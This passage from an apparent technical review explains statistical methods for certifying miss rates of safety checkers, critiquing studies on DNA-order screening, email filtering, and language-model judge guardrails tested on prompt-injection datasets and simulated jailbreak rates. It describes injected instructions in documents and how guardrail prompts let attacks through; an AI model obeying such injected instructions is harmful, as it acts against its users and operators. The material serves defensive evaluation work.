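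This argument does not apply to named groups, because their members recur in the calibration data. Developers gain little by trying to protect every possible group above a certain size. If each group containing at least a share s of the inputs must meet the limit α, a developer can calibrate to a stricter overall limit of αs. For methods that put a range around a numerical prediction, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that hardly anything better is possible when inputs vary continuously. Developers therefore have to choose in advance which groups to protect.

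*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for overlooked groups by training a second model to predict where a calibrated system will fail. For a checker with a target miss rate of 5%, the second model would predict which unsafe cases the checker misses. If it does better on held-out cases than a constant prediction of 5%, the miss rate must differ from the target for some kinds of input. The test doesn't require predefined groups, but a negative result doesn't prove that every group is protected, because a better model might have found a pattern.

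## DNA-order screening: very low miss rates from few hazardous examples

Small groups are hard to certify because they contain few unsafe examples. A very low target miss rate creates the same shortage even in a single group. Companies that make DNA to order face both problems. They screen orders for sequences that encode hazardous proteins, and one miss could do great harm, so they want a miss rate far below 5%. A new hazard may also be unlike any the screener has seen. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) applied conformal risk control to this task with a sample of 200 hazards and reported no misses.

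### Ten held-out families

Hasan sampled 200 toxins and 400 benign proteins from a public database. Ten families (groups of related species) each supplied at least five toxins. Hasan held out one of these families at a time and tested the screener on its toxins and twice as many benign proteins. Hasan used 70% of the remaining records for training and 30% for calibration. Each round therefore had 51 to 58 toxins for calibration and 5 to 29 for testing.

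The score combines three measures: how much the protein's sequence overlaps with those of known hazards, how hazardous five language models rate the protein based on its database entry, and how closely the text of that entry resembles the entries of known hazards. A logistic regression combines them using non-negative weights, so raising one measure never lowers the score.

With a 5% target, α(n + 1) was between 2.6 and 2.95 in every round, so the threshold was the second-lowest score among the calibration hazards. Over the ten rounds, the screener caught all 138 test hazards and flagged one of the 276 benign proteins.

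### Why 55 hazards can't support a 0.1% limit

As with the driver warnings, a rank rule with n calibration hazards can't guarantee an average miss rate below 1/(n + 1) unless it flags everything. Hasan had an average of 55.5 calibration hazards per round, so the lowest rate the rule could guarantee was 1.77%. Guaranteeing 0.1%, Hasan's goal for real use, takes at least 999 hazards, 18 times as many.

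Even with 999 hazards, the guarantee holds only on average across calibration draws. The resulting threshold's true miss rate would exceed 0.1% in 37% of them. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, the zero-miss formula from the fire alarm example requires 2,995 hazards, and the screener must catch every one.

Hasan points out that the database holds about 6,000 suitable toxins, which would supply about 1,800 for calibration in each round. That is enough for the average guarantee, but about 17% of calibration draws would still lead to a true miss rate above 0.1%. Reaching 2,995 would require setting aside half of the toxins for calibration.

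A larger collection of records doesn't help unless it contains more hazardous examples. In *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, Foo and Chang (2026) show that in a logistic model of a rare medical outcome, information grows with the number of real events, and records generated from existing ones add no information. When they applied their method to infant deaths, 300,000 births were too few to certify decisions about high-risk cases.

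More calibration hazards would make a 0.1% limit certifiable, but not necessarily usable. With 1,800 of them, the threshold for that target is the lowest of 1,800 scores. A single toxin with an uninformative database entry, or a single benign protein mislabelled as a toxin, could pull the threshold so low that the screener flags almost every order. The fire detectors had this problem with a handful of images in which they found nothing. The false-alarm rate at 0.1% would therefore depend on how well the score handles its worst cases, so Hasan is only partly right to conclude that the shortage of calibration data, and not the choice of algorithm, limits certified screening.

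### How a weak score led to flagging everything

Hasan also calibrated a screener that used sequence overlap alone. It flagged every benign protein in all ten rounds.

The make-up of the sample may explain this. Of the 200 toxins, 62 belonged to none of the ten larger families, so about 19 of them would have landed in each calibration set. Many of these probably had no close relative among the training hazards, in which case their sequences would overlap with known hazards no more than a benign protein's does. The rule allows only one miss among the calibration hazards, so two toxins with the lowest possible score are enough to bring the threshold down to that score, and every benign protein then scores at or above it. Lowering the target miss rate can't help, because it makes the rule stricter.

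Hasan's overlap measure counts shared fragments of five amino acids and leaves out the refinements of real alignment programs. Hasan couldn't test a DNA company's screening procedure because companies don't publish them. The result therefore doesn't show that the searches these companies run are worthless.

The other two measures did much better under the same rule. Language-model ratings alone gave no misses and an average false-alarm rate of 1.75%. Text similarity alone missed one hazard and gave false alarms on 6.85% of benign proteins. The two together made no errors. Adding sequence overlap raised the average false-alarm rate to 0.5%. Hasan therefore describes the overlap measure as mildly harmful, but one protein accounts for the whole difference.

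### Zero misses in small families

A test on a few hazards can't establish a low miss rate, even if the screener catches them all. The table gives the highest miss rate compatible with zero misses at 95% confidence, using the Clopper-Pearson bound. The last column gives the ceiling Hasan reports for the same family, which comes from a different calculation.

| Hazards in held-out family | Misses | Upper bound on miss rate | Hasan's ceiling |
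|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% | 49% |
| 11 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
| 22 | 0 | 13% | 35% |
| 29 | 0 | 10% | 24% |

For the smallest family, the screener could miss almost half of all such hazards and still have a 5% chance of catching all five of these. Hasan acknowledges that the uncertainty is wide. Pooling all 138 hazards would lower the bound to 2.1%, but that figure is too optimistic. Each round had its own trained model and threshold, and toxins from related species resemble one another, so the 138 hazards carry less information than 138 independent draws.

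The task may also have been easier than real screening. A protein counted as a hazard if the database's curators had given it the keyword "Toxin", and the keyword list is part of the entry that the language models and the text-similarity measure used. Hasan's description of the method doesn't mention removing that keyword. If it stayed in, the screener could read the label from the entry. The language models' instructions also named some well-known toxins as examples, including ones whose families might be held out. Hasan also assumes that every order comes with the database entry the screener needs, although the paper's account of current practice mentions only a sequence and customer information.

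### The penalty for an unseen family

Holding out a family deliberately breaks exchangeability, because the new hazards come from a source that isn't in the calibration set, so the 5% guarantee no longer applies. Hasan replaces it with a looser limit that adds the *total variation distance* between the old and new scores.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Let P be the distribution of scores among hazards like those in the calibration set and Q the distribution in the new family. "The score is below the threshold t" is one event, so

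Q(score < t) ≤ P(score < t) + TV(P, Q)

The left side is the miss rate in the new family. The first term on the right is the miss rate among familiar hazards, which averages at most α over calibration sets. The average miss rate in the new family is therefore at most α + TV(P, Q).

This limit covers the worst case. If the distance is 0.2, the limit allows for a fifth of the hazards having moved from above the threshold to below it. A shift that raises the scores of new hazards would be harmless, but it would increase the distance just as much.

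Hasan estimated the distance by sorting the scores into 50 equal bins and comparing the two histograms. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, which gives ceilings of 24% to 49% with α at 5%. Hasan calls these ceilings certified in the paper's summary, but concedes in the limitations section that the histogram distance is a coarse approximation and not an upper bound.

The approximation can overestimate or underestimate the true distance. Suppose the scores of familiar hazards are spread evenly over 20 bins and the new family's scores have the same distribution. Five test hazards can occupy at most five of those bins, so the histograms will differ by about 0.75 although the true distance is zero. Binning can also hide a real shift. If the familiar hazards in a bin all score just above the threshold and the new ones all score just below it, the histograms match, but the screener misses every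 new hazard in that bin.

More data or narrower bins would not turn the estimate into a certificate. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) proves that, without assumptions about the two distributions, no useful upper confidence bound on their total variation distance exists, however large the samples. Suppose, for example, that the new family's scores can take only a million values, drawn at random from the old distribution. A few hundred scores from the new family would look just like scores from the old one. But if old scores vary continuously, they have probability 0 of landing on any of those million values, while new scores always do, so the distance is 1.

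The miss rate depends only on how often hazards score below the threshold, which is easy to bound by counting misses among labelled hazards from the new family. The table gives these upper bounds. They are lower than Hasan's ceilings for all ten families, and they are valid if the hazards within a family are independent draws. Both the bounds and the histogram require hazards from the family, so neither can be calculated for a family that nobody has sampled yet.

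A guarantee for unseen families is possible if the families are exchangeable. The developer would treat each family as one case, with the share of its hazards that the screener misses as the loss, and apply conformal risk control to families that played no part in training. The sample size is then the number of families. Limiting the average loss to 5% requires at least 19 families, and limiting it to 0.1% requires at least 999. Hasan's ten could support a limit of 9.1% at best, and only if the developer needed none of them for training. If the 6,000 toxins in the full database came from a few dozen families, the sample size would be only a few dozen.

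### What a better score can do

In Hasan's test, switching from sequence overlap to the combined score cut the false-alarm rate from 100% to almost zero with the same hazardous calibration examples. It didn't lower the minimum miss rate that n such examples can guarantee, which is 1/(n + 1).

Luo and colleagues' result for the driver warning system also applies here. It implies that a rank rule that held misses to 0.1% with 55 hazards would have to flag at least 94% of benign orders, even if its score separated them perfectly from hazards. Flagging fewer at that miss rate requires information beyond the ranks, which has to come from assumptions.

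### Extrapolating below the lowest score

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that conformal prediction fails at targets below 1/(n + 1) because they require extrapolation beyond the calibration data. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, provides a formula for this. For many common distributions, the scores below a low cut-off u approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

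P(score < u − y, given score < u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here y is the distance below the cut-off, β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite distance. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/β). If ξ is positive, very low scores are much more common. A developer fits β and ξ to the lowest calibration scores, then finds the threshold at which the formula gives the target miss rate.

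The threshold depends heavily on ξ. Suppose there are 55 calibration hazards, and the eight lowest scores are on average one point below the ninth-lowest, which serves as the cut-off. About 14.5% of hazards then score below the cut-off, and for a miss rate of 0.1% the formula has to equal 0.0069. The threshold should then be 2.8 points below the cut-off if ξ is −0.5, 5.0 points below if ξ is 0, and 11.1 points below if ξ is 0.5. Eight scores are too few to reliably tell these values of ξ apart, and a wrong choice could lead to far more misses than intended or a very large number of false alarms.

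*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this formula to put ranges around numerical predictions at very high confidence levels. Its coverage guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds only in the limit as the data grow, and it depends on assumptions about the tail. This is much weaker than the finite-sample guarantee proved for ranks, particularly since the method is meant for cases where data are scarce.

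Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, adapted the approach to classifiers that must miss fewer than one in n unsafe cases. Their method places the threshold beyond the most extreme unsafe example, by a margin estimated from roughly the √n most extreme ones. Their proof assumes that ξ is not positive and that the Pareto formula becomes accurate quickly. The second assumption fails for some ordinary distributions, such as the log-normal. They write that the assumptions are "difficult, and in some cases impossible, to verify" and treat the theory mainly as motivation for the algorithm.

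They tested it on records of 303,036 Brazilian public employees, including 428 corruption cases. Each test set had about 86 corruption cases and 60,500 other employees. With thresholds set at the most extreme known cases, the classifier on average missed 1.6 corruption cases per test set and cleared 1,744 of the other employees. With the extra margin, it missed 0.1 and cleared 860. This lowered the miss rate from about 1.9% to 0.1%, but the classifier flagged almost 99% of the employees with no recorded corruption.

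On credit-card fraud, the same version of the method missed 0.6 cases per test set and cleared 4,929 legitimate transactions. The Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, applied to a logistic regression, missed 0.7 and cleared 12,196. The extra assumptions therefore reduced misses only slightly there and led to many more false alarms. Gruffaz and colleagues also warn that the method is sensitive to mislabelled examples, because one wrong label can move the extreme value it starts from.

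The shortage of unsafe examples also limits how well these methods can be tested. Even if a classifier missed none of 428 independent corruption cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 0.7% (3/428). Extrapolation is meant to reduce the number of unsafe examples needed, but confirming that it has reached its target miss rate still takes the full number.

### Simulating rare misses in stages

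A developer who can generate new cases at will can also study rare failures with *subset simulation*, an established method in structural engineering that breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. For example, an event with probability 1 in 100,000 can be the last of five stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10 given the one before.

The simulation draws random cases, scores how close each is to failure and keeps the closest tenth. It then makes small random changes to these cases to generate new ones that are at least as close, and repeats this until it reaches failures. Multiplying the proportions from each round gives the probability of failure. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate that this takes about 100,000 samples for a probability of 1 in 100,000, compared with 10 million for direct sampling at a relative error of 10%.

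Engineers normally have to write the score by hand. Wang and colleagues instead compute it from a neural network's internal representations, using examples of failures and normal cases. In a test on images of handwritten digits, where direct sampling could supply the true answer, their method's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than a traditional version's. However, the failures had a probability of about 0.4%, which is not very rare.

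They then estimated how often users would get a language model to produce prohibited content. The estimates differed by 2.6% on average from reference values, which were uncertain by about 28%. Prohibited content was rare in this experiment mainly because the researchers assumed that only a small share of users attack, such as 1 in 1,000. They multiplied that share by the success rate of the simulated attacks, which was between 5% and 25%.

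The staged part of this calculation estimates how often the score passes a cut-off, but some cases past the cut-off are not real failures. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a factor from labelled data, which is the share of cases past the cut-off that are failures divided by the share of failures that are past the cut-off. The second share is a catch rate, so estimating it again requires labelled failures. The factor also varies with the kind of attack. When they applied the factor from one style of attack to another, the estimate was off by 42%. Recalculating the factor on the new attacks reduced the error to 2.9%.

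The method's guarantee limits how far the estimate can exceed the true probability, but safety requires a limit on underestimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true probability, or 20 times when δ is 5%. An estimate of 0.1% therefore implies, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least 0.005%, but sets no upper limit on it. The paper's appendix describes the reported probability as a valid upper bound, which doesn't follow from the inequality it proves.

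For a DNA screener, the larger obstacle to estimating the miss rate by simulation is that nobody has a realistic model of the hazardous orders customers might place. The estimate could be far from the real miss rate if the simulation left out a family of hazards.

### A 95% guarantee that failed in 46% of splits

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, August 2026) shows what can happen when a system acts on an error limit that its data can't support. Saka tested software that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The software decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a lawyer. Saka wanted at most 5% of the automatic decisions in each class to be wrong, with 95% confidence, and used the Clopper-Pearson bound to choose the thresholds.

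Only about 10% of the 1,000 cases in the data ended with the court finding no violation. Saka randomly split the cases in half 200 times, each time choosing thresholds on one half and measuring errors on the other. The error rate for the common class exceeded the limit in 1.5% of the splits, well within the allowed 5%, but the error rate for the rarer class exceeded it in 46%.

Saka blames the small number of no-violation cases. That explains why the software couldn't certify the limit, but not why it broke the limit so often, because a valid method with too few examples clears nothing and so makes no automatic errors. The failure rate was also 46% in a smaller experiment that had, by Saka's count, a third as many no-violation cases for calibration. If scarcity alone were the cause, the larger experiment should have had a lower failure rate.

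The software probably kept clearing cases in the rarer class when no threshold had passed, which suggests a fault in the procedure. With 1,000 cases, half of the data contains about 51 no-violation cases. Even if the software had cleared all 51 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would have been 5.7%, above the limit. Saka puts the number of no-violation cases in each half at about 75, but the software decided only 14% of cases automatically, or about 70 of the 500 in each half. Most of those 70 would have had to be no-violation cases for the test to pass.

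The way Saka chose the thresholds could have added to the problem. The software searched a grid for the thresholds that cleared the most cases while meeting the bound, and Saka mentions no correction for the number of thresholds tried. Bates and colleagues proved that miss rates don't need this correction, but their proof doesn't apply here because the error rate among cleared cases can rise or fall as a threshold moves.

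Some of the 46% may also be noise, because Saka compared the limit with the error rate observed in the second half of the data. If the software cleared only 12 no-violation cases there and its true error rate was exactly 5%, it would make at least one error 46% of the time, and one error in 12 is an observed rate of 8%. The published results don't show how much each cause contributed. With about 51 examples of the rarer class, the software could keep the promised limit only by sending every case that looked like a no-violation to a lawyer.

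## A language-model guardrail: testing many candidates and limiting both kinds of error

Testing many settings can turn up one that looks safe only by luck. Bates and colleagues' rule needs no correction for this when raising a threshold can only increase misses, but prompts have no such order. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) used Learn-then-Test to choose among twenty guardrail prompts and limit the share of attacks that the chosen prompt would let through.

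### Twenty prompts for one judge

The guardrail is a general-purpose language model that takes in a text and outputs either BLOCK or ALLOW. Many hosted models don't return the probabilities behind an answer, so a developer has no score to set a threshold on. The developer can still change the system prompt, the standing instructions that specify what to block.

The simpler of the paper's two methods, certified prompt search (CPS), writes all its prompts before testing any. It draws twenty random samples from the training data and runs GEPA on each. GEPA is an existing program that revises a prompt in response to the prompt's mistakes. CPS then tests the twenty prompts on held-out attacks and discards those it can't certify. From the rest, it picks the prompt that lets through the largest number of harmless texts. The other method, CRISP, keeps rewriting prompts after feedback from the held-out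 attacks and needs a different proof.

Two of the four data sets contain prompt injections, texts that try to override a model's instructions. In BIPIA, the malicious instructions appear inside otherwise harmless documents, while in the smaller Deepset they come directly from the user. For certification, Jawad and colleagues held out 903 attacks and 897 harmless texts from BIPIA, and 149 attacks and 248 harmless messages from Deepset. The other two data sets test whether the judge catches replies that leak a confidential system prompt or private information.

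The judges were two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini, with random variation in their answers turned off. If a judge gave an unreadable answer, the guardrail let the text through, which counted as a miss if the text was an attack.

### Testing each candidate

Learn-then-Test treats every candidate prompt as unsafe until the data show otherwise, so the *null hypothesis* for each prompt is that its true miss rate is above α. The *p-value*, which measures the evidence against this hypothesis, is the probability that a prompt with a true miss rate of exactly α would do at least as well as this one did. The binomial sum from the umbrella algorithm gives this probability. A prompt with a miss rate above α is even less likely to do this well, so an unsafe prompt gets a p-value of u or less with probability at most u. For partial misses, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a different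 p-value that works for any loss between 0 and 1.

A single prompt passes if its p-value is at most δ. With no misses among n attacks, the p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ. If α and δ are both 10%, the p-value first falls below δ at 22 attacks.

When we test twenty prompts instead of one, each needs to face a stricter test. Suppose all twenty have true miss rates just above 10%, and a prompt passes if it catches all 22 attacks in its test. Each prompt has almost a 10% chance of passing. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one unsafe prompt passed would be 87%.

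The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of candidates, N, so a prompt passes only if its p-value is at most δ/N. Each unsafe prompt then passes with probability at most δ/N. Since there are at most N unsafe prompts, adding these probabilities shows that the chance of any unsafe prompt passing is at most δ. This sum doesn't require the test results to be independent, so the bound still holds when all the prompts face the same attacks and tend to miss the same ones.

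With twenty prompts, the p-value has to be 0.5% or less, and a prompt with no misses needs 51 attacks to pass. The number grows slowly with the size of the list, and even a thousand prompts would need only 88. But most prompts miss some attacks, and the correction also reduces how many misses a prompt may have:

| Held-out attacks | Limit on miss rate | Misses allowed, one candidate | Misses allowed, twenty candidates |
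|---|---|---|---|
| 149 (Deepset) | 10% | 9 | 5 |
| 149 (Deepset) | 20% | 23 | 17 |
| 903 (BIPIA) | 10% | 78 | 67 |
| 903 (BIPIA) | 20% | 164 | 149 |

The guarantee covers every prompt that passes, so the developer can choose any of them, even by reusing the same data. Jawad and colleagues compare Clopper-Pearson bounds with α instead of computing p-values, which gives the same decisions.

### Four settings without a certificate

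The researchers set δ to 10% and tried three limits for each judge on the two prompt-injection data sets. The table shows how the prompts chosen by CPS performed on separate test data.

| Judge | Limit on miss rate | BIPIA: misses | BIPIA: false alarms | Deepset: misses | Deepset: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 6% | 16% | No certificate | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 12% | 14% | 5% | 3% |
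| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25% | 12% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | No certificate | – | No certificate | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | No certificate | – | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 17% | 14% | 15% | 0% |

All eight certified prompts stayed within their limits. The short prompt the optimiser started from had missed between 29% and 60% of attacks. On the two leak-detection tasks, with a 30% limit, the chosen prompts missed 21% of system-prompt leaks and 15% of privacy leaks.

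No prompt passed in the other four settings, for different reasons. With GPT-4o mini on Deepset, the main problem at the 10% limit was probably the small number of attacks. The prompt that CPS certified at the 20% limit missed 5% of test attacks, or 3 of 55. The corrected test at the 10% limit allows at most five misses in 149 attacks, and if the prompt's true miss rate is 5%, it has only a 24% chance of meeting that requirement. With BIPIA's 903 attacks, such a prompt would almost certainly pass.

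For GPT-5.4 mini on BIPIA, no prompt passed at the 20% limit, so every prompt in the pool must have missed at least 150 of the 903 attacks, or 16.6%. Those miss rates were too high to meet a 10% limit, and collecting more attacks would not have changed that. At the 20% limit, the correction for testing many prompts may be why none passed, because a prompt tested alone could have missed up to 164 attacks and still passed.

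### Testing in a fixed order

A developer who can guess which candidates are safest can avoid dividing δ. In *fixed-sequence testing*, the developer ranks the candidates from expected safest to least safe before looking at the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full δ, and stops at the first one that fails. Every candidate that passed gets a certificate.

The proof depends only on the test of the first unsafe candidate in the order. The procedure cannot reach a later unsafe candidate unless this one passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The probability of certifying any unsafe candidate is therefore also at most δ.

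CPS could have ranked its prompts by how many training attacks they missed. The first prompt on Deepset could then have passed with up to nine misses instead of five, and a prompt with a true miss rate of 5% would have had a 79% chance of passing instead of 24%. But if the first prompt fails, the developer gets no certificate, even if the prompt ranked second would have passed easily.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe compromises between the two methods. A developer can start from several points in the order and divide δ among them. More generally, the developer can give each candidate its own share of δ and, when a candidate passes, transfer its share to chosen neighbours. These schemes are valid if the developer sets the order and the shares without looking at the calibration results.

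### Limiting false alarms as well

CPS picks the certified prompt with the highest observed pass rate for harmless messages, but it doesn't limit false alarms. A prompt that blocks everything would always meet a limit on misses. Jawad and colleagues prove only a limit on how far the chosen prompt's pass rate can fall below that of the best certified prompt. With 248 harmless messages, that limit is 22 percentage points at 90% confidence. If every certified prompt blocks many harmless messages, so will the chosen one. Jawad and colleagues list controlling misses and false alarms together as an open problem for their methods.

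Learn-then-Test can already limit both misses and false alarms for a fixed list of prompts. For each prompt, the null hypothesis is that it breaks at least one of the two limits. The developer computes one p-value from the missed attacks and another from the blocked harmless texts, then uses the larger. This is valid because, if a prompt breaks the miss limit, the larger p-value can be at most u only if the p-value for misses is also at most u, which has probability at most u. The same argument applies if the prompt breaks the false-alarm limit, so the developer doesn't need to divide δ between the two limits.

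Suppose a developer tests one prompt on the Deepset certification data, with limits of 10% on both errors and δ at 10%. The prompt misses 8 of 149 attacks and blocks 15 of 248 harmless messages. The p-values are 3.2% for misses and 2.0% for false alarms, and the prompt passes because the larger is below 10%. If it were one of twenty candidates, the larger p-value would have to be 0.5% or less, so it would fail. A prompt that missed only 2 attacks but blocked 24 harmless messages would fail even if tested alone, despite its low miss rate, because its p-value for false alarms is 49%.

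Yang and Wang (2026), in *SafeRestore*, applied two limits to software that enhances microscope images of semiconductors before a detector looks for defects. The software either returns an image automatically or sends it to a person. Among the returned images that contain a defect, the detector may largely overlook the defect in at most 15%. It may mark too much clean surface in at most 15% of all returned images. The authors trained the system five times. In two runs they found no usable setting, and in the other three they got these counts:

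| Run | Defects largely overlooked | p-value | Too much clean surface marked | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 | 20 of 169 | 15% | 21 of 182 | 11% | Fails |
| 211 | 14 of 158 | 1.6% | 12 of 169 | 0.1% | Passes |
| 223 | 1 of 123 | Below 0.1% | 15 of 133 | 14% | Fails |

Yang and Wang allowed a 10% chance of a false certificate and gave 5% to each limit. They didn't need to split it, so their certificate holds with 95% confidence rather than 90%. Using the full 10% for each test would not have changed any result in the table.

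They also warn against training several systems and deploying whichever one passes, because choosing among five systems this way multiplies the bound on the error probability by five. To avoid this, a developer must divide δ among the five systems or test the chosen one on new data.

### Two thresholds with a person between them

Sometimes no threshold can meet both limits. In Tong and colleagues' artificial example, the threshold must be at most about 0.35 to keep misses to 5%, but at least about 1.65 to keep false alarms to 5%. More calibration data would not help, because meeting both limits would require the centres of the safe and unsafe scores to be about 3.3 standard deviations apart instead of 2.

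The alternative is to use both thresholds. The system passes cases below 0.35, flags those at or above 1.65, and sends the rest to a person. In the example, the person would review 31% of the safe cases and 31% of the unsafe ones (157 of every 500 in each group). A better checker would reduce this share.

A developer can calibrate the lower threshold on unsafe examples and the upper one on safe examples. To be confident that both limits hold at once, the developer must now split δ between the two calibrations, because each selects its own threshold and either could go wrong by chance. If the lower threshold is above the upper one, no review is necessary, and any single threshold between them meets both limits. The limits cover only automatic decisions, so the reviewer's mistakes add to the total error. In the phone-agent experiment, nearly all the actions that the second-stage model let through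 were harmful.

When thresholds interact, the developer has to test them in pairs. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this for an image classifier with one threshold to reject unfamiliar images and another to set how many possible labels to return. They allowed the classifier to reject at most 5% of ordinary images and to leave out the correct label for at most 1% of the images it accepted. With about a million pairs to search, the Bonferroni correction would have been very strict, so they used the scheme that passes shares of δ to neighbouring pairs. In repeated trials with δ at 10%, the chosen pair exceeded a limit about 10% of the time. The scheme therefore used the whole error allowance, whereas Bonferroni usually leaves much of it unused.

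### Direct control of false alarms in email

ConformalGuard, an email system by Bista and colleagues, limits false alarms directly but does not control misses. It calculates a p-value for each new email by counting how many of the n legitimate calibration emails score at least as high, adding one and dividing by n + 1. With 2,000 legitimate calibration emails and a 1% limit, the system flags a new email only if at most 19 of them score as high or higher. This is split conformal prediction with the classes exchanged, and its limit on false alarms holds on average.

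The table compares it with the plug-in thresholds the researchers chose using validation emails. Misses are malicious or unwanted emails, including ordinary spam, that got through.

| Model | Plug-in: false alarms | Plug-in: misses | Conformal: false alarms | Conformal: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 11.3% | 0.1% | 43.6% |

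All three models met the 1% false-alarm limit, but GPT-4o missed almost half of the bad emails. It returned only ten different scores, so the loosest permitted threshold was far stricter than necessary. Averaging the scores from three GPT-4o runs with some randomness gave 105 different scores and reduced misses to 27%, with false alarms at 0.5%. Bista and colleagues conclude that a developer should reject a model that misses too much at the required false-alarm rate.

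Their system also has people review borderline emails. It clears emails with p-values above 10%, sends those between 1% and 10% to an analyst and those between 0.5% and 1% to a specialist, and blocks the rest automatically. On average, at most 10% of legitimate emails go to a person or get blocked, and the system blocks at most 0.5% of them automatically.

With Claude's scores, the system would block 73% of the bad emails, send 24% to a person and clear 3%. That 3% was measured on test data, and the calibration doesn't limit it. Limiting it would require calibrating the clearing threshold on bad emails. The system would also create a lot of review work, because it would send a person about 5.8% of legitimate emails, or roughly 2,900 a day for the example company, which receives 50,000 emails a day.

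### Harm that returns at a stricter threshold

A stricter threshold can increase some kinds of harm. Xie, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Low-Light Pipeline Generate?*, studied a system that brightens dark photographs. It starts with one model's version of the whole photograph and replaces patches with a second model's output wherever a learned score predicts an improvement. They count a photograph as harmed if the result resembles a well-lit reference less closely than the first model's version did. A stricter threshold allows fewer replacements, but it can harm a previously unharmed photograph by removing a good patch that had made up for a bad one.

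For one pair of models, they tried four ways to choose a threshold that harms at most 10% of photographs:

| Rule | Harmed validation photographs |
|---|---|
| Plug-in: keep observed harm within the limit | 30.8% |
| First-safe: use the loosest threshold at which each calibration photograph is unharmed | 20.0% |
| Safe-suffix: also require each photograph to be unharmed at every stricter threshold | 16.9% |
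| Learn-then-Test | 4.6% |

The safe-suffix rule replaces the original loss with one that counts a photograph as harmed if harm occurs at the current threshold or any stricter one. This loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so the rank argument applies and the average guarantee holds. The 16.9% could be bad luck, although Xie and colleagues treat it as a failure that their audit repaired. They calibrated on only about 30 photographs, and even if those were independent draws, about 15% of calibration sets that size would produce a true harm rate above 15%.

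The Learn-then-Test procedure started at the strictest threshold and moved towards looser ones, with δ at 5%. With 30 photographs and a 10% limit, a threshold passes only if it harms none of them, because a single harmed photograph raises the p-value from 4% to 18%. The procedure protected against harm that returns, but it was very cautious, and for another pair of models it certified no threshold.

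### Why few language-model answers earned a certificate

The share of errors among the answers a system returns can rise or fall as the threshold moves, as with harm among the phone agent's executed actions. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) studied 716 combinations of language model, data set, confidence score and error limit. The tasks included answering questions and extracting names or structured data from text. The system returns an answer only if its confidence score is high enough.

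Kotte used a fixed-sequence scan from the strictest threshold to the loosest and proved that it works even when the error rate changes direction, if the developer sets the list of thresholds in advance. But when the error rate changes direction, the scan may stop at a bad threshold before reaching good ones.

With limits between 5% and 20%, Kotte could certify only 51 to 80 of the 716 combinations, depending on the statistical test. But over five random splits of the data, fewer than 1 in 200 certified combinations exceeded their limit on test data.

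The number is low partly because the models made too many errors. Suppose 240 of 1,000 answers are wrong, which is close to the largest model's average error rate at finding names in news text. Even with a perfect score, which would let the system withhold only wrong answers, it would have to withhold 156 of them to bring the error rate among returned answers down to 10%. In general, if the overall error rate μ is above α, the system must withhold at least a fraction (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers.

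Outside the structured-data task, real scores based on token probabilities ranked a worse answer as more suspicious than a better one only 48% to 62% of the time, where 50% is chance. Scores based on agreement among ten sampled answers did so 60% to 82% of the time. With a weak score, the system withholds many good answers and may never reach the limit.

The scan may have added to the problem. Kotte considered every threshold at which the system returned at least 20 calibration answers and began with the strictest. But 20 answers are too few to pass any of the three tests at a 10% limit, even if all are correct. With no errors, the most sensitive test requires at least 49 answers, and the least sensitive requires 150. If the strictest threshold returned fewer than the test required, the scan stopped immediately, even if a later threshold would have passed. Starting at a threshold that returns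 enough answers would avoid this. It would also keep the guarantee, because a developer can count the returned answers from the scores without looking at which are correct.

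## The same guardrail rewritten after feedback: how reusing calibration data voids a bound

Jawad and colleagues could safely test twenty guardrail prompts on one set of attacks because they wrote every prompt before testing any. But developers usually test a guardrail, look at what it missed, rewrite it and test it again. If they use the same unsafe cases each time, the later results no longer support the guarantee.

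### Twenty attempts at one test

Suppose a developer wants to certify with 95% confidence that a checker misses fewer than 10% of unsafe cases. If the test has 29 unsafe cases, the checker has to catch them all. A checker that truly misses 10% catches all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so a single test rarely certifies a checker that misses 10% or more.

If the developer tries twenty such checkers with independent errors, at least one passes about 62% of the time (1 − 0.953²⁰). Collecting 29 new cases for each attempt doesn't help, because each attempt still has a 4.7% chance of passing by luck. A Bonferroni correction for twenty tests helps, but each checker then has to catch 57 out of 57 cases.

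The problem gets worse when the developer can see which cases the checker missed. A checker that misses 10% typically misses about three of the 29 cases. If the developer adds those three texts to a blocklist and reruns the test, the checker catches all 29, although its true miss rate has barely changed. Correcting for the number of attempts can't fix this, because one rewrite is enough to pass.

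### Quieter forms of reuse

Other kinds of reuse are easier to overlook, and each breaks an assumption behind the guarantee.

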